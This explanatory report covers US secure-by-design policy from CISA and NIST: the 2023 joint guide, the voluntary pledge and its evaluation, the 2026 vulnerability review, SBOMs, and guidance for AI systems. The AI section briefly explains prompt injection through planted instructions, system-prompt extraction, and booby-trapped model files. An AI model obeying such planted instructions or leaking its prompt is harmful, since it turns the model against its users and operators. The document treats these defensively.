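# CISA, NIST and secure-by-design guidance for large language models

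## What is secure by design, and what do CISA and NIST do?

Secure by design is the principle that technology makers should build reasonable protection against attack into their products, from the first plans to the end of each product's life, instead of leaving that work to customers. In the United States, two federal agencies have largely defined the principle as it stands today. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has campaigned for it since April 2023, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the development practices that a company would follow to apply it. Both have since applied their work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to products built on them.

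### Who pays for a flaw

Nearly all software ships with flaws, and the industry has long fixed them after the sale. When someone finds a security flaw, the company that made the product writes a patch, and each customer then has to notice, test and install it at its own expense. Customers who are slow or short of staff stay exposed. If an intruder exploits the flaw first, the software company usually loses much less than the customer and the other people harmed, such as patients whom hospitals have turned away after a breach.

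The market does little to correct this. A buyer comparing two products can see the price and the features but can hardly tell which has fewer security flaws, so a company that delays a release for six months to harden it may gain nothing. On its *Secure by Design* campaign home page, CISA complains of a burden placed "disproportionately on the shoulders of consumers and small organizations". The White House had just said much the same in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, and CISA quoted its line that end users "bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks".

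CISA and nine other agencies set out the remedy in April 2023 in a joint guide, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. The others included the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber authorities of Britain, Germany and Australia. Eight more foreign agencies had signed by October, when CISA announced a longer edition. The Australian Cyber Security Centre has the full text on its site under the title *Vulnerable by design*.

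Much of the agencies' case is about scale. Manufacturers often ship a product with its protections switched off and supply a "hardening guide" that explains how to switch them on. Millions of customers, many of them without the expertise, then have to do a job that a few manufacturers could do once. Some of the guides would not keep an attacker out even if the customer followed every step. Some manufacturers also charge extra for security features such as single sign-on, which lets an organisation's staff reach all their programs through one well-guarded login. Manufacturers have defended the charge by saying that few customers ask for such features and that they cost money to maintain. The agencies replied that every feature costs money to maintain, and that few manufacturers charge separately for keeping a customer's data intact.

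They conceded that secure development may cost more at the start but claimed that it saves on patching later, without giving figures for either. *Secure-by-Design (and Demand)*, from the practitioner's newsletter Resilient Cyber, was sceptical that suppliers would adopt secure design voluntarily, since security costs money and they are in business to make a profit. It added that insecurity also brings recovery costs, regulatory trouble and lost trust.

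The agencies' favourite comparison is with cars. Buyers don't pay extra for a seatbelt, they argue, so they shouldn't pay extra for a secure login. The comparison is good, but it also supports regulation, which the agencies did not intend. American carmakers put belts in every new car from 1968 because a federal standard required it. CISA had no such standard, so it had to rely on persuasion and on customers who ask hard questions before they buy.

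### The three principles

The guide is addressed to manufacturers, and its advice hangs on three principles.

The first principle is to take ownership of customers' security outcomes. A company should judge itself by what happens to its customers rather than by the size of its security budget. The principle covers how well the product resists attack, which protective features it has (such as audit logs, or multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password) and how those features are set by default. The agencies described a common failure in which a company repairs a faulty input field, then repairs the same fault elsewhere in the product each time researchers find it, but never removes the cause. They also objected to companies blaming a breach on the customer for not turning on a setting. If the setting would have stopped the attack, the company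 should consider turning it on for everyone, free of charge.

The second principle is to embrace radical transparency and accountability. Companies should publish information they normally keep private, including the share of administrators who use multi-factor authentication, how many customers run the latest version, the kinds of attack the designers planned for, and a complete record of past flaws and their causes. The agencies rejected the usual objection that this gives attackers a roadmap, saying attackers do well without one. They called the evidence for this overwhelming but cited none at that point. They also argued that as long as every company keeps its methods secret, each has to learn the same lessons from scratch, a claim that is easier to check against experience.

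The third principle is to lead from the top. Engineers can know what is wrong with a product but lack the power to delay its launch, so the agencies wanted a named senior executive in charge, regular reports to the board, and promotions and bonuses that reward customer security. They took the idea from industrial quality control and quoted the quality expert J. M. Juran, who knew of no company that had become a leader in quality without its top managers personally leading the effort.

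The agencies said that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities. But they claimed that a large share of vulnerabilities comes from a small number of root causes, and that a manufacturer can eliminate those causes through design.

### Secure by default

Secure by design includes being secure by default, which means a product is safe to use as delivered, with little or no configuration and at no extra cost.

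A home router, the box that connects a household to the internet, shows how the two ideas differ. Suppose the manufacturer gives every unit the same password. Anyone who has read one manual can then log in to every unit whose owner never changed it, and many owners never will. The old remedy was a page in the manual asking the owner to choose a new password. The agencies recommended that manufacturers either give each device its own strong password or require the owner to choose one before setup can finish. Either measure protects owners who never read the manual.

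Secure by design covers that decision and many earlier ones. Before writing any code, the router's engineers would draw up a threat model, an account of who might attack the device and how. They might choose a programming language that rules out common memory errors, and plan how to deliver updates years after the sale. The router needs both a unique password and sound software, because an attacker could get in by using a password that everyone knows or by sending a malformed message from the internet that exploits a software flaw.

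Customers may still change the settings, so the agencies proposed replacing the hardening guide with a "loosening guide". The product would start in its safest practical state, and the guide would describe in plain language the risk a customer takes on by removing each protection.

### Flaws in families

A vulnerability class is a family of flaws with the same root cause. The best-known example is SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a web form. If the visitor types part of a command instead of a surname, the database executes it and may reveal or delete its contents. The programmer can try to filter out suspicious characters, but must do so at every form, and a single oversight leaves the database open to attack. A parameterised query is a better solution. The program sends the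 database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank, so the database treats the text only as data. A company that uses parameterised queries everywhere removes the whole class and no longer has to find and fix each flaw separately.

The industry needs records to see which classes of flaw persist. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public numbering system for known software flaws. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that programmers use to record events. A CVE record can also name the type of weakness behind the flaw, and the agencies pressed manufacturers to fill in that field because nobody can count flaws by cause without it. They warned against using a company's CVE total as a score, because the total will rise when a company starts looking harder for its own mistakes and reports them honestly.

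When the Log4j flaw became public in December 2021, many organisations could not tell whether they were running Log4j, because it was deep inside products they had bought. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components, meant to let customers search for the flawed component when a flaw is announced. It does not fix the flaw, and its accuracy depends on how well the supplier knows what went into the product.

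### The two agencies

CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, it describes itself as the nation's cyber defence agency and the national coordinator for the security of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. It advises private companies on product security through guides and warnings, but it cannot order a software company to redesign a product. The 2023 guide carries a disclaimer that it does not automatically serve as a regulatory document.

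CISA can issue binding directives only to federal civilian agencies, for instance telling them to patch a certain flaw by a certain date. The armed forces and the intelligence services look after their own systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on a June 2026 executive order, also lists national security systems, Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) systems and civilian federal systems separately.

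NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, is the country's measurement institute. It calibrates instruments, keeps official time and runs an Office of Weights and Measures. It also maintains the National Vulnerability Database, which builds on CVE records, and writes computer security standards and guidance that organisations around the world use. NIST does not enforce these publications, which become compulsory only when somebody with the authority, such as Congress or a government purchaser, requires them. Its security work on AI, listed in slides for a January 2026 workshop, includes a general framework for managing AI risk, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems and a software platform for testing them (NIST, 2026).

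The two bodies' work meets in the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's Special Publication 800-218. CISA and its partners told manufacturers what they should be responsible for. For the practices that would get them there, they referred manufacturers to the SSDF, and matched many of their own recommendations to its numbered tasks. NIST sorted the practices into four groups:

- Prepare the organisation. The company settles its security requirements, responsibilities and tools in advance. It might decide, say, which classes of flaw must be absent before a release can go out.
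- Protect the software. The company guards its code against theft and tampering, and keeps a record of what went into each release. SBOMs come in here.
- Produce well-secured software. This is the largest group, and covers design, coding, review and testing. Parameterised queries belong to it, as do memory-safe languages and the vetting of components from outside.
- Respond to vulnerabilities. The company takes reports from outside researchers, repairs what they find, and traces each flaw to its cause so that it does not return.

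In the SSDF, NIST described practices and the results they should have, but left the method to the company. As CISA and its partners pointed out, the framework is not a checklist. This makes it usable for a bank, a game studio or a pacemaker manufacturer, but it also means that two companies can both truthfully say they follow the SSDF and do rather different things. In July 2024 NIST added a supplement for generative AI, SP 800-218A.

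### From language model to product

A large language model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights. The developer trains the model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the weights until the model is good at predicting how a text continues. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. To turn the model into a product, a company adds ordinary software around it. The company writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's words ("you are the assistant of a travel agency; discuss only travel"). It may add retrieval, in which software finds passages in a store of documents and gives them to the model with the question. It may also connect tools, which are functions the model can call to search the web, run a program or send an email. The system prompt, documents and question all reach the model as one sequence of text. This allows prompt injection,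 in which the model follows an instruction planted in material it was only supposed to read. Often one company trains the model, another builds the product and a third buys it, so "the maker" is harder to identify than it is with a router.

An AI agent is a system in which the model chooses and carries out actions. A chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon writes an answer, but an agent asked to arrange the trip searches for flights, picks one, fills in the booking form, finds that the card has expired, and decides what to try next, perhaps without consulting anybody. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines agents as systems that interact with an environment, receive information and execute actions autonomously in pursuit of a specified goal. Such a system typically consists of at least one generative model plus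 "scaffolding", the software that gives it tools, and it may contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. Agents raise different security concerns from chatbots because their errors can lead to actions, taken with whatever access the owner has given them, and not just to bad text.

### Why recent documents say "super intelligence"

The title of that last document reflects an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full text. Under the order, federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial", Trump said that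 day, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

Trump's order defines the new term, "superintelligence," as whatever existing law already calls artificial intelligence. It gives his science adviser 60 days to propose a separate definition for Congress to consider. The new usage can mislead readers who know the older meaning, a system that far surpasses people at almost everything, because an "SI system" in a federal document from the autumn of 2026 may be a customer-service chatbot.

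Agencies need not rewrite earlier documents, so both "AI" and "SI" (super intelligence) are now in use. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework keeps its name, but the institute's main page on the subject, online since 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). NIST last edited that page on 30 September 2026, the day after the signing. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its November bulletin announcing the report is titled *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

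The change also affected the centre at NIST that tests advanced models and works with their developers. It began as the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* then announced it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since the autumn of 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks, which include helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and testing models for risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. In November the same page still listed an assessment of a Chinese model under the name CAISI.

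## How did CISA promote secure by design, and did software makers change?

CISA promoted secure by design first through the joint guide, published in April 2023 and revised that October, and from May 2024 through a pledge that more than 250 software companies signed. It is hard to establish whether those companies' products became safer as a result, because the pledge let each company choose how to measure its own progress, and CISA's main figures on exploited flaws don't separate signatories from everyone else.

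### From a guide to a pledge

The April 2023 guide described what a responsible manufacturer would do, but it gave CISA no way to tell which manufacturers were doing it. In the October revision, CISA and its partners kept the three principles, added recommendations under each, and addressed makers of AI systems and models for the first time. The new partners came from Norway, South Korea, Israel, Japan, Singapore and the Czech Republic, along with a network of government response teams in the Americas. The revised guide still had no list of companies that had agreed to any of its recommendations.

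The pledge supplied the list. It covers enterprise software, meaning products for organisations, whether the customer runs them on its own machines or uses them over the internet. A company that signed promised to work for a year towards seven goals, which CISA set out at the launch:

- Multi-factor authentication: measurably increase its use across the company's products.
- Default passwords: reduce them. The two remedies that ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* lists are the ones the 2023 guide had recommended.
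- Vulnerability classes: significantly reduce one or more whole classes of flaw, such as SQL injection.
- Security patches: get more customers to install them.
- Vulnerability disclosure policy: publish a policy that allows outsiders to test the products, tells them where to report a flaw, and promises no legal action against people who follow it in good faith.
- CVE records: issue them promptly for serious flaws, and state accurately what type of weakness lay behind each one.
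- Evidence of intrusions: make it easier for customers to find out whether somebody has broken in, for instance by giving them better logs.

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is voluntary and not legally binding. It asks only for a good-faith effort, so a company could miss all seven goals without breaking the pledge. A company that makes measurable progress on a goal should publish how it did so within a year of signing. If a company makes no measurable progress, CISA encourages it to explain privately what it tried and what got in the way, and preferably to tell the public too.

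Companies quickly signed CISA's secure-by-design pledge. GovCIO Media's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA’s Secure-by-Design Pledge* reported 68 signers at launch, and Government Technology's *More Software Companies Sign Federal Secure by Design Pledge* later reported nearly 160. CISA then wrote of "over 250" companies. Some accounts give about 300, which may be a later count, but CISA's own figure is safer to use.

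The early signatories included Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Cisco and IBM, whose software is widely used. Some signatories believed they were already doing the work. In CISA's *Statements of Support for the Secure by Design Pledge*, AWS's head of security said the company had followed secure-by-design practices since "day one", and Google's vice-president for cybersecurity resilience said much the same of Google. Claroty, which sells security for industrial equipment, said it already met or exceeded most of the goals. Industry also helped develop the pledge. A representative of the data-storage company NetApp, who also chaired the technology industry's coordinating council, thanked CISA for working with the council on it.

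The pledge may still be useful. A company that already has good practices may improve them, and one that publishes its methods may help others. But if signatories turn out to have safer products than other companies, that wouldn't by itself show that the pledge worked, because their products may have been safer before they signed.

### What the signatories achieved

Halfway through the pledge's first year, Jack Cable, a senior technical adviser at CISA who helped lead the effort, told The Record that the agency was already seeing "significant impacts" and that the pledge had exceeded expectations. CISA later wrote that more and more companies were reporting good progress.

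These judgements come from the people who ran the programme, and they rest at least partly on what companies chose to report about themselves. The companies' statements of support don't help much either, since they only show enthusiasm at the time of signing.

The design of the pledge makes a better assessment difficult. Under the goal on vulnerability classes, for example, one company might work on SQL injection in its main product while another works on memory errors across everything it sells. Both could truthfully report progress, but nobody could add the two results together. Judging how ambitious either company had been would also require knowing how many such flaws its products had at the start.

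Outsiders could check some of the goals themselves. CVE records are public, and disclosure policies should be. A researcher could compare how often signatories and similar companies that did not sign named the type of weakness in their CVE records before and after May 2024. This comparison would be much more informative than another round of progress reports, though the researcher would have to allow for the fact that signatories had volunteered. Checking default passwords would take more work, because someone would have to obtain the products and examine them. Measuring the share of customers who use multi-factor authentication or install patches promptly would require figures that often only the company has.

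### The August 2026 review

In August 2026 CISA published its *CISA Vulnerability Review* for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 (October 2023 to September 2025). CISA wanted to record which flaws were in use before AI tools made new ones much easier to find. In its announcement, reprinted in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, CISA said attackers mostly scan for simple, known flaws and have little need for advanced techniques. *Tips to Address Software Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026), which summarizes the review, reports that insecure software was still the norm.

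CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used. In its most quoted finding, CISA reported that 41.5% of the entries belong to what MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, calls "stubborn weaknesses". MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the numbered list from which CVE records take their weakness types, and each year it ranks the 25 most dangerous types. The stubborn ones have appeared in that ranking every year, or nearly every year, since 2019. *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026) gives the catalogue's size at the end of the review period as 1,422 entries, so the percentage comes to about 590 flaws.

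Press accounts differ on what the 41.5% figure measures. Gale and Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) both apply it to stubborn weaknesses. They separately report that three of today's ten most common weakness types would have met MITRE's 2007 standard for "unforgivable" ones. MITRE reserved that harsher label for well-documented mistakes that an attacker can find and exploit with almost no effort. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*, applied the 41.5% to weaknesses considered unforgivable nearly two decades ago, and seems to have merged the two findings.

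Gale names six weaknesses that CISA considered the main causes of real break-ins. The first three are SQL injection and two related weaknesses that let an attacker make a program run the attacker's own commands or code. The fourth is path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. The fifth is a missing login check on a critical function. The sixth and most frequent is improper input validation, a failure to check that incoming data has the form the program expects. For two years in a row, CISA's own testers, who attack organisations' systems by invitation, found it the most useful way to break in.

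Memory errors also rank high among exploited flaws. In languages such as C and C++, a program can write past the end of the memory it has reserved, and an attacker may be able to use the overflow to take control. Researchers constantly report cross-site scripting, which plants an attacker's code in a web page that other people visit, but according to Lagonsin it ranks near the bottom of the list of flaws attackers use. A manufacturer that counts its own bug reports to decide which class of flaw to eliminate could easily choose the wrong one.

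CISA blames the persistence of these weaknesses on company culture and a failure to adopt secure-by-design practices, not on technical difficulty. This is mostly convincing for SQL injection, whose remedy has long been known and costs little, but less so for memory errors. Help Net Security pointed out that eliminating memory errors often means rewriting a lot of code in a safer language, which can take years and a lot of money.

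### Why 41.5% does not show that the pledge failed

Help Net Security complained that CISA had not explained why years of voluntary pledges had "underdelivered". It assumed that the pledges had failed, but the 41.5% figure can't establish that.

Most of the catalogue's entries are older than the pledge. CISA started the catalogue in November 2021 and rarely removes anything. Cyble's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Surged 20% in 2025* (2026) counted 245 additions in 2025, which brought the total to 1,484. SecurityWeek (2026) gives Cyble's figure for 2024 as 185. Subtracting both years' additions leaves about 1,050 flaws at the start of 2024, four months before the first company signed. Those flaws made up nearly three quarters of the entries at the end of CISA's review period. Even if every signatory had stopped making these mistakes on the day it signed, the overall percentage would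 have fallen slowly.

New entries can also concern very old software. SecurityWeek reported that 94 of the flaws CISA added in 2025 had become public in 2024 or earlier, and that the oldest was a 2007 flaw in Microsoft Office. A few weeks into 2026, CISA added a Windows flaw with a 2008 CVE number. Computer Weekly's *Flaws in Google and Microsoft products added to Cisa catalogue* (2026) inferred that attackers were targeting organisations still running discontinued software. Microsoft signed the pledge in 2024, but that could not change code it had shipped before 2008. Even a flaw that became public in 2025 may be in code written ten years earlier.

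The timing also weakens the case for the pledge. The first 68 companies had until May 2025 to show progress, less than five months before the review period closed. A company that signed in October 2024 was still within its one-year window when the period closed.

The catalogue also covers products from companies that never signed the pledge, so a single percentage for the whole catalogue cannot show whether signatories did better or worse than the rest. There is no comparison group, and no estimate of what would have happened without the pledge.

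The catalogue also covers only some of the flaws that attackers use. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation independently, found evidence of attacks on 884 flaws in 2025. Gale calculated that CISA's 245 additions that year come to about 28% of that number. Gale's employer, Oligo, sells software that catches attacks in progress, so it has an interest in showing that lists of known flaws are not enough. CISA has reason to be cautious about adding flaws, since federal civilian agencies have to fix whatever it lists. Because the catalogue is incomplete, a type of flaw's share of the entries may differ from its share of all attacks.

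Finally, the definition makes a high number likely. MITRE's annual ranking partly reflects how common each weakness is, so a type that appears every year is bound to account for many flaws, probably including many exploited ones.

The figure is better evidence for a claim CISA and its partners made in 2023, that a small number of root causes accounts for much of the security problem. Attackers are still getting in through mistakes that programmers have known how to avoid for years. So the pledge had a sensible target, but to find out whether it met that target, somebody would have to compare products that signatories designed after they signed with similar products from other companies.

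### Voluntary promises and incentives

Apart from the 41.5% figure, critics can point to incentives as a reason to doubt the pledge. It doesn't change the reward for shipping early or how costs are divided after a breach. PJ Media's *CISA Needs to Hold Software Makers Accountable* (2026), a partisan opinion column, compares voluntary security to voluntary speed limits, which careful drivers follow while everyone else keeps speeding.

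gHale cites estimates from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, that an organisation has a 10% chance of a ransomware attack each year and that the average incident costs $3.7 million. Multiplying the two gives a crude expected loss of $370,000 a year. The manufacturer whose flaw may have let the attackers in bears little of that cost. Sachin Kode, head of security at the vendor ArmourCode, told Lagonsin that the industry knows how to prevent command injection and hard-coded passwords but has an "incentive and execution gap".

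CISA argues that customers can change software makers' incentives. Its Secure by Demand guidance gives buyers questions to ask suppliers and encourages them to make security a condition of the contract. Buyers might ask which vulnerability classes the supplier has eliminated, whether it provides an SBOM, whether the product has phishing-resistant login by default, and whether the basic price includes security logs. CISA reasons that if enough buyers ask, suppliers with bad answers will lose business. It compared this to the public campaigns that taught Americans to judge the safety features of their cars, and hoped for "a seismic shift in software security". It added that demand would not be enough without accountability inside companies, from the chief executive to the developer.

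The pledge could help such a buyer, but a signature shows only that a company promised to try. Jason Kikta, then head of security at the software company Automox, overstated its value when he called it "an objective mechanism" for telling which vendors were responsible partners. A published account of what the company did in the year after signing would be more useful, and a buyer could reasonably ask any signatory for one.

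CISA's reply works best for large customers. A bank or a government department can hold up a contract until it gets an answer, but a dental practice buying accounting software probably can't. Consumers and small businesses, the groups the campaign was meant to relieve, have the least bargaining power. A big customer's demands might improve the product for everyone who buys it, or the supplier might sell the improvement as an expensive extra, as some already do with single sign-on.

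The PJ Media columnist preferred legal liability, limited to preventable failures caused by negligent development. This would change software makers' incentives directly, but it would require deciding what counts as negligent. That would be easy for a new product open to SQL injection, but hard for a twenty-year-old C program that its maker could replace only at great expense. CISA had no power to impose liability. It could ask companies to own their customers' security outcomes, but Help Net Security observed that vendors resist this phrase because it hints at legal liability.

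### After the programme's leaders left

Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had led the initiative together, resigned from CISA in April 2025, while the agency was losing staff. CISA said the principles still stood. That December, its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) described MITRE's ranking as integral to CISA's Secure by Design and Secure by Demand initiatives. That mention is thin evidence that anyone was still recruiting signatories or pressing them for results. The August 2026 review was more substantial, as was a guide that CISA and four allied agencies had published a month earlier.

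The July guide covers how suppliers should handle reports of flaws from outside researchers, expanding on two of the pledge's goals. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), the agencies advised suppliers to acknowledge a report within two or three business days and to allow the widest possible testing, since attackers ignore any limits. Suppliers should promise researchers that good-faith work is authorised under anti-hacking laws. They should not fix flaws without disclosing them, and should issue CVE numbers even for flaws their own staff discover. They should also keep researchers' reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them.

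CISA had just learned this last lesson itself. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, had found access keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository. Nine emails went unanswered. He also tried CISA's platform for reporting vulnerabilities, but CISA had meant it for flaws affecting the wider community, not its own. The agency found out about the problem in May 2026, when an investigative reporter asked about it. Six days before the guide came out, CISA published an account of the affair. It admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined" and that it had no plan for this kind of incident and had to write one during it. Valadon praised the agency for its openness, which was a fair example of the radical transparency it asks of manufacturers. The episode also suggests that an organisation can believe in a pledge goal, and even write the guidance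 on it, without meeting it.

Lord and Zabierek continued the campaign outside government, launching a non-profit, the Software Safety Institute, on 9 November 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, credited them with helping to persuade hundreds of companies to take the pledge. In their launch statement, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) wrote that the industry's incentives reward speed to market over customer safety. They noted that AI tools are now uncovering flaws that have sat in products for years, and that much of the advice in response tells customers to patch faster. They thought customers could not keep up, though they didn't call the advice wrong.

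The institute plans to measure the state of software security, change the market forces and policies that shape it, and raise what the public expects of software makers. The first two aims closely match gaps in CISA's pledge, which had no common measure of results and did not change the rewards for releasing software early. Zabierek and Lord did not describe the aims this way, but their plan to change policy incentives suggests they thought voluntary promises were not enough.

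Their early work is modest. It includes an audio documentary about why memory errors have persisted for decades, and a response to NIST's request for ideas on modernising the National Vulnerability Database. In the response, written with Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, they argued that the database's main problem is that nobody is accountable for the quality of a record when it is created, rather than a shortage of processing capacity. They wanted software makers to take that responsibility. Better records would make it easier to count flaws by cause and by manufacturer, and so to check some of the signatories' claims. How much of this the institute can do depends partly on donations, which its founders are now seeking.

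## How did CISA extend secure by design to AI?

CISA extended secure by design to AI by arguing that AI is software and its makers should start with the security practices other software makers already know. Between 2023 and 2026, the agency and its partners applied this approach to model files, testing, training data and open-source models. They wrote the early documents for companies that build AI, and the 2025 and 2026 guides on data and open-source models mainly for organisations that use AI.

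### The argument that AI is software

Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, set out the reasoning in August 2023. Christine Lai was CISA's AI security lead and Jonathan Spring a senior technical adviser, and they wrote partly in reaction to the "mysticism" they saw in discussions of AI. The core of their argument is short:

1. AI is a type of software.
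2. Makers of software should make it secure by design and by default.
3. Makers of AI should therefore do the same.

They also claimed that flaws peculiar to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. Suppose an attacker wants a bank's model to approve a bad loan. The attacker could look for an unusual input that fools the model. But if the bank runs the model on an unpatched server, the attacker could also break in through a known vulnerability and change the answer directly. Protecting the model against unusual inputs would achieve little until the bank patched the server.

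The core argument is hard to reject because a language model runs on ordinary computers inside ordinary programs, which are still open to old attacks. Existing security practices are therefore necessary, but they may not be enough, and Lai and Spring didn't claim they were. They wrote that some practices would need additions for AI, and that managing data for AI differs in important ways from managing it for other software.

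The claim about priorities is weaker because it depends on the ordinary software being easier to attack than the model. That was plausible for the AI-specific attacks they described, which came from computer vision. In those, altered inputs make a car misbehave or hide an object from a security camera's software. They gave no examples of attacks on language models, although ChatGPT had come out the previous November. With prompt injection, an attacker may only have to send an email that the model will read, and fully patching the server doesn't prevent that.

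Lai and Spring also thought AI engineers were accumulating technical debt, the extra work later caused by shortcuts that save time now. They expected commercial pressure to make this worse. The shortcuts they had in mind were mundane, and they named four practices that would fix some of them.

### Four demands, applied to a language model

The first demand was that software guard against hidden code in the model files it opens. A developer who downloads a language model gets a file of numbers called weights. In some formats, including Python's "pickle" format, the file can also contain instructions that the developer's computer runs while loading it. An attacker can therefore publish a model that chats normally but steals passwords from anyone who opens it. Developers can protect themselves by using formats that hold only numbers, or by opening the file on an isolated machine.

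The same software should use memory-safe languages. Weights aren't written in a programming language, so this advice applies to the program that reads the file and, by extension, to the engine that runs the model. Programmers often write such engines in C++ for speed, so a malformed model file could trigger a memory error.

The AI industry should also adopt CVE numbers or something like them. These work well for a flaw in the program that loads a model, because the record can list the affected and fixed versions. They fit less well when users can talk a model into revealing its system prompt, because further training may make this rarer without ending it, leaving no fixed version to list. CISA and its allies have since issued a disclosure guide for suppliers of all kinds. According to Help Net Security, the July 2026 guide recommends publishing advisories in a common format and never behind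 a paywall. That would help a company whose product depends on several other companies' models.

The last demand, that SBOMs should list models and the data behind them, has led to the most further work. For a chatbot, the SBOM would list the model and its training data as well as the ordinary code. If researchers found that someone had tampered with a dataset, customers could search for products that depend on it. They couldn't patch the model the way they patched Log4j, so somebody would have to retrain or replace it.

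Nobody had agreed in 2023 on what such a list should contain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) cites Lai and Spring's sentence as an early call for SBOMs for AI, which the G7 cyber agencies later echoed. Those agencies published a concept paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and a list of minimum elements on 12 May 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) began from Lai and Spring's premise that AI systems are also software systems, so the AI elements supplement the ordinary SBOM. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the group sorted the elements into seven clusters. France's cyber agency expects the document to change as AI does, according to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The list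 is voluntary, and Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with parallel duties in the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect.

On 29 July 2026, CISA and 17 other agencies revised the list for software in general in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The revised list applies to AI systems but has no AI-specific fields, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026). The agencies referred readers to the G7 document for those fields and identified AI software as an area that needs more work.

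Two of the general changes could still matter considerably for language models. An SBOM should now cover components at every level, whereas the old version required only the top level. Many companies further train somebody else's model, so a full list might have to include several parent models. The SBOM's author should also distinguish information it lacks from information it is withholding. A company could still keep its training data secret but would have to disclose that it was withholding the information.

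### The joint guidelines of November 2023

Three months after the post, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published much fuller advice, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Twenty-three organisations put their names to it, and contributors included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. CISA stressed in its announcement that the guidelines applied to every type of AI system, not just the most advanced models. The agencies repeated the three secure-by-design principles, aligned their recommendations with NIST's SSDF and divided the work into four stages.

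In the design stage, a company should first ask whether AI is the right tool, then work out who might attack the system and what harm would follow if the model misbehaved. It should weigh security when choosing a model, and a simpler one may be better because it is easier to understand and debug. Like Lai and Spring, the agencies said a company should treat imported model weights as untrusted code. If the model can trigger actions, such as changing files, the company should limit which ones and require users to opt in to the riskier capabilities.

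During development, the company holds its AI suppliers to the same standards as its other suppliers and has a replacement ready for anything critical. It keeps track of its models, data, prompts and logs, since an attacker might want any of them. It documents its system prompts, where the training data came from, what the model is for and how it might fail. The agencies warned that technical debt was likely to be high because AI products change quickly and the field has few settled protocols.

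After deployment, an attacker might steal the model by copying its weights, or query it so many times that its answers reveal how it works or what data it learned from. The company should control access to the model's files and watch for suspicious patterns of queries. As soon as training ends, it should publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so that recipients can check they have the genuine model. It should also test the system's security before release, give customers good audit logs at no extra charge, and ideally make the safest setting the only option.

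Once the product is running, the company should monitor how the model behaves and, as far as privacy law allows, what people type into it. It should also install updates automatically by default. This is standard secure-by-design advice, but it is harder to follow with a language model. A router's owner rarely notices a security update, but a new version of a model may answer the same prompt differently and break the product built on it. The agencies anticipated this and advised companies to treat a major update like a new version, offer customers a preview, and label versions so that customers can test the change.

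Most of this would be familiar to a software engineer, as Lai and Spring would have hoped. The agencies went further than Lai and Spring by naming prompt injection as a new kind of attack on language models, but only in the introduction. None of the recommendations in the four stages is specific to prompt injection. The closest are the limits on what the model can do and the checks on its inputs.

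### Who answers for the model and who for the product

In the simplest arrangement, a provider develops and maintains the system, and a user gives it inputs and gets outputs. The agencies acknowledged that this arrangement was becoming less common, because providers increasingly put other companies' models and data into their own products. They defined a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

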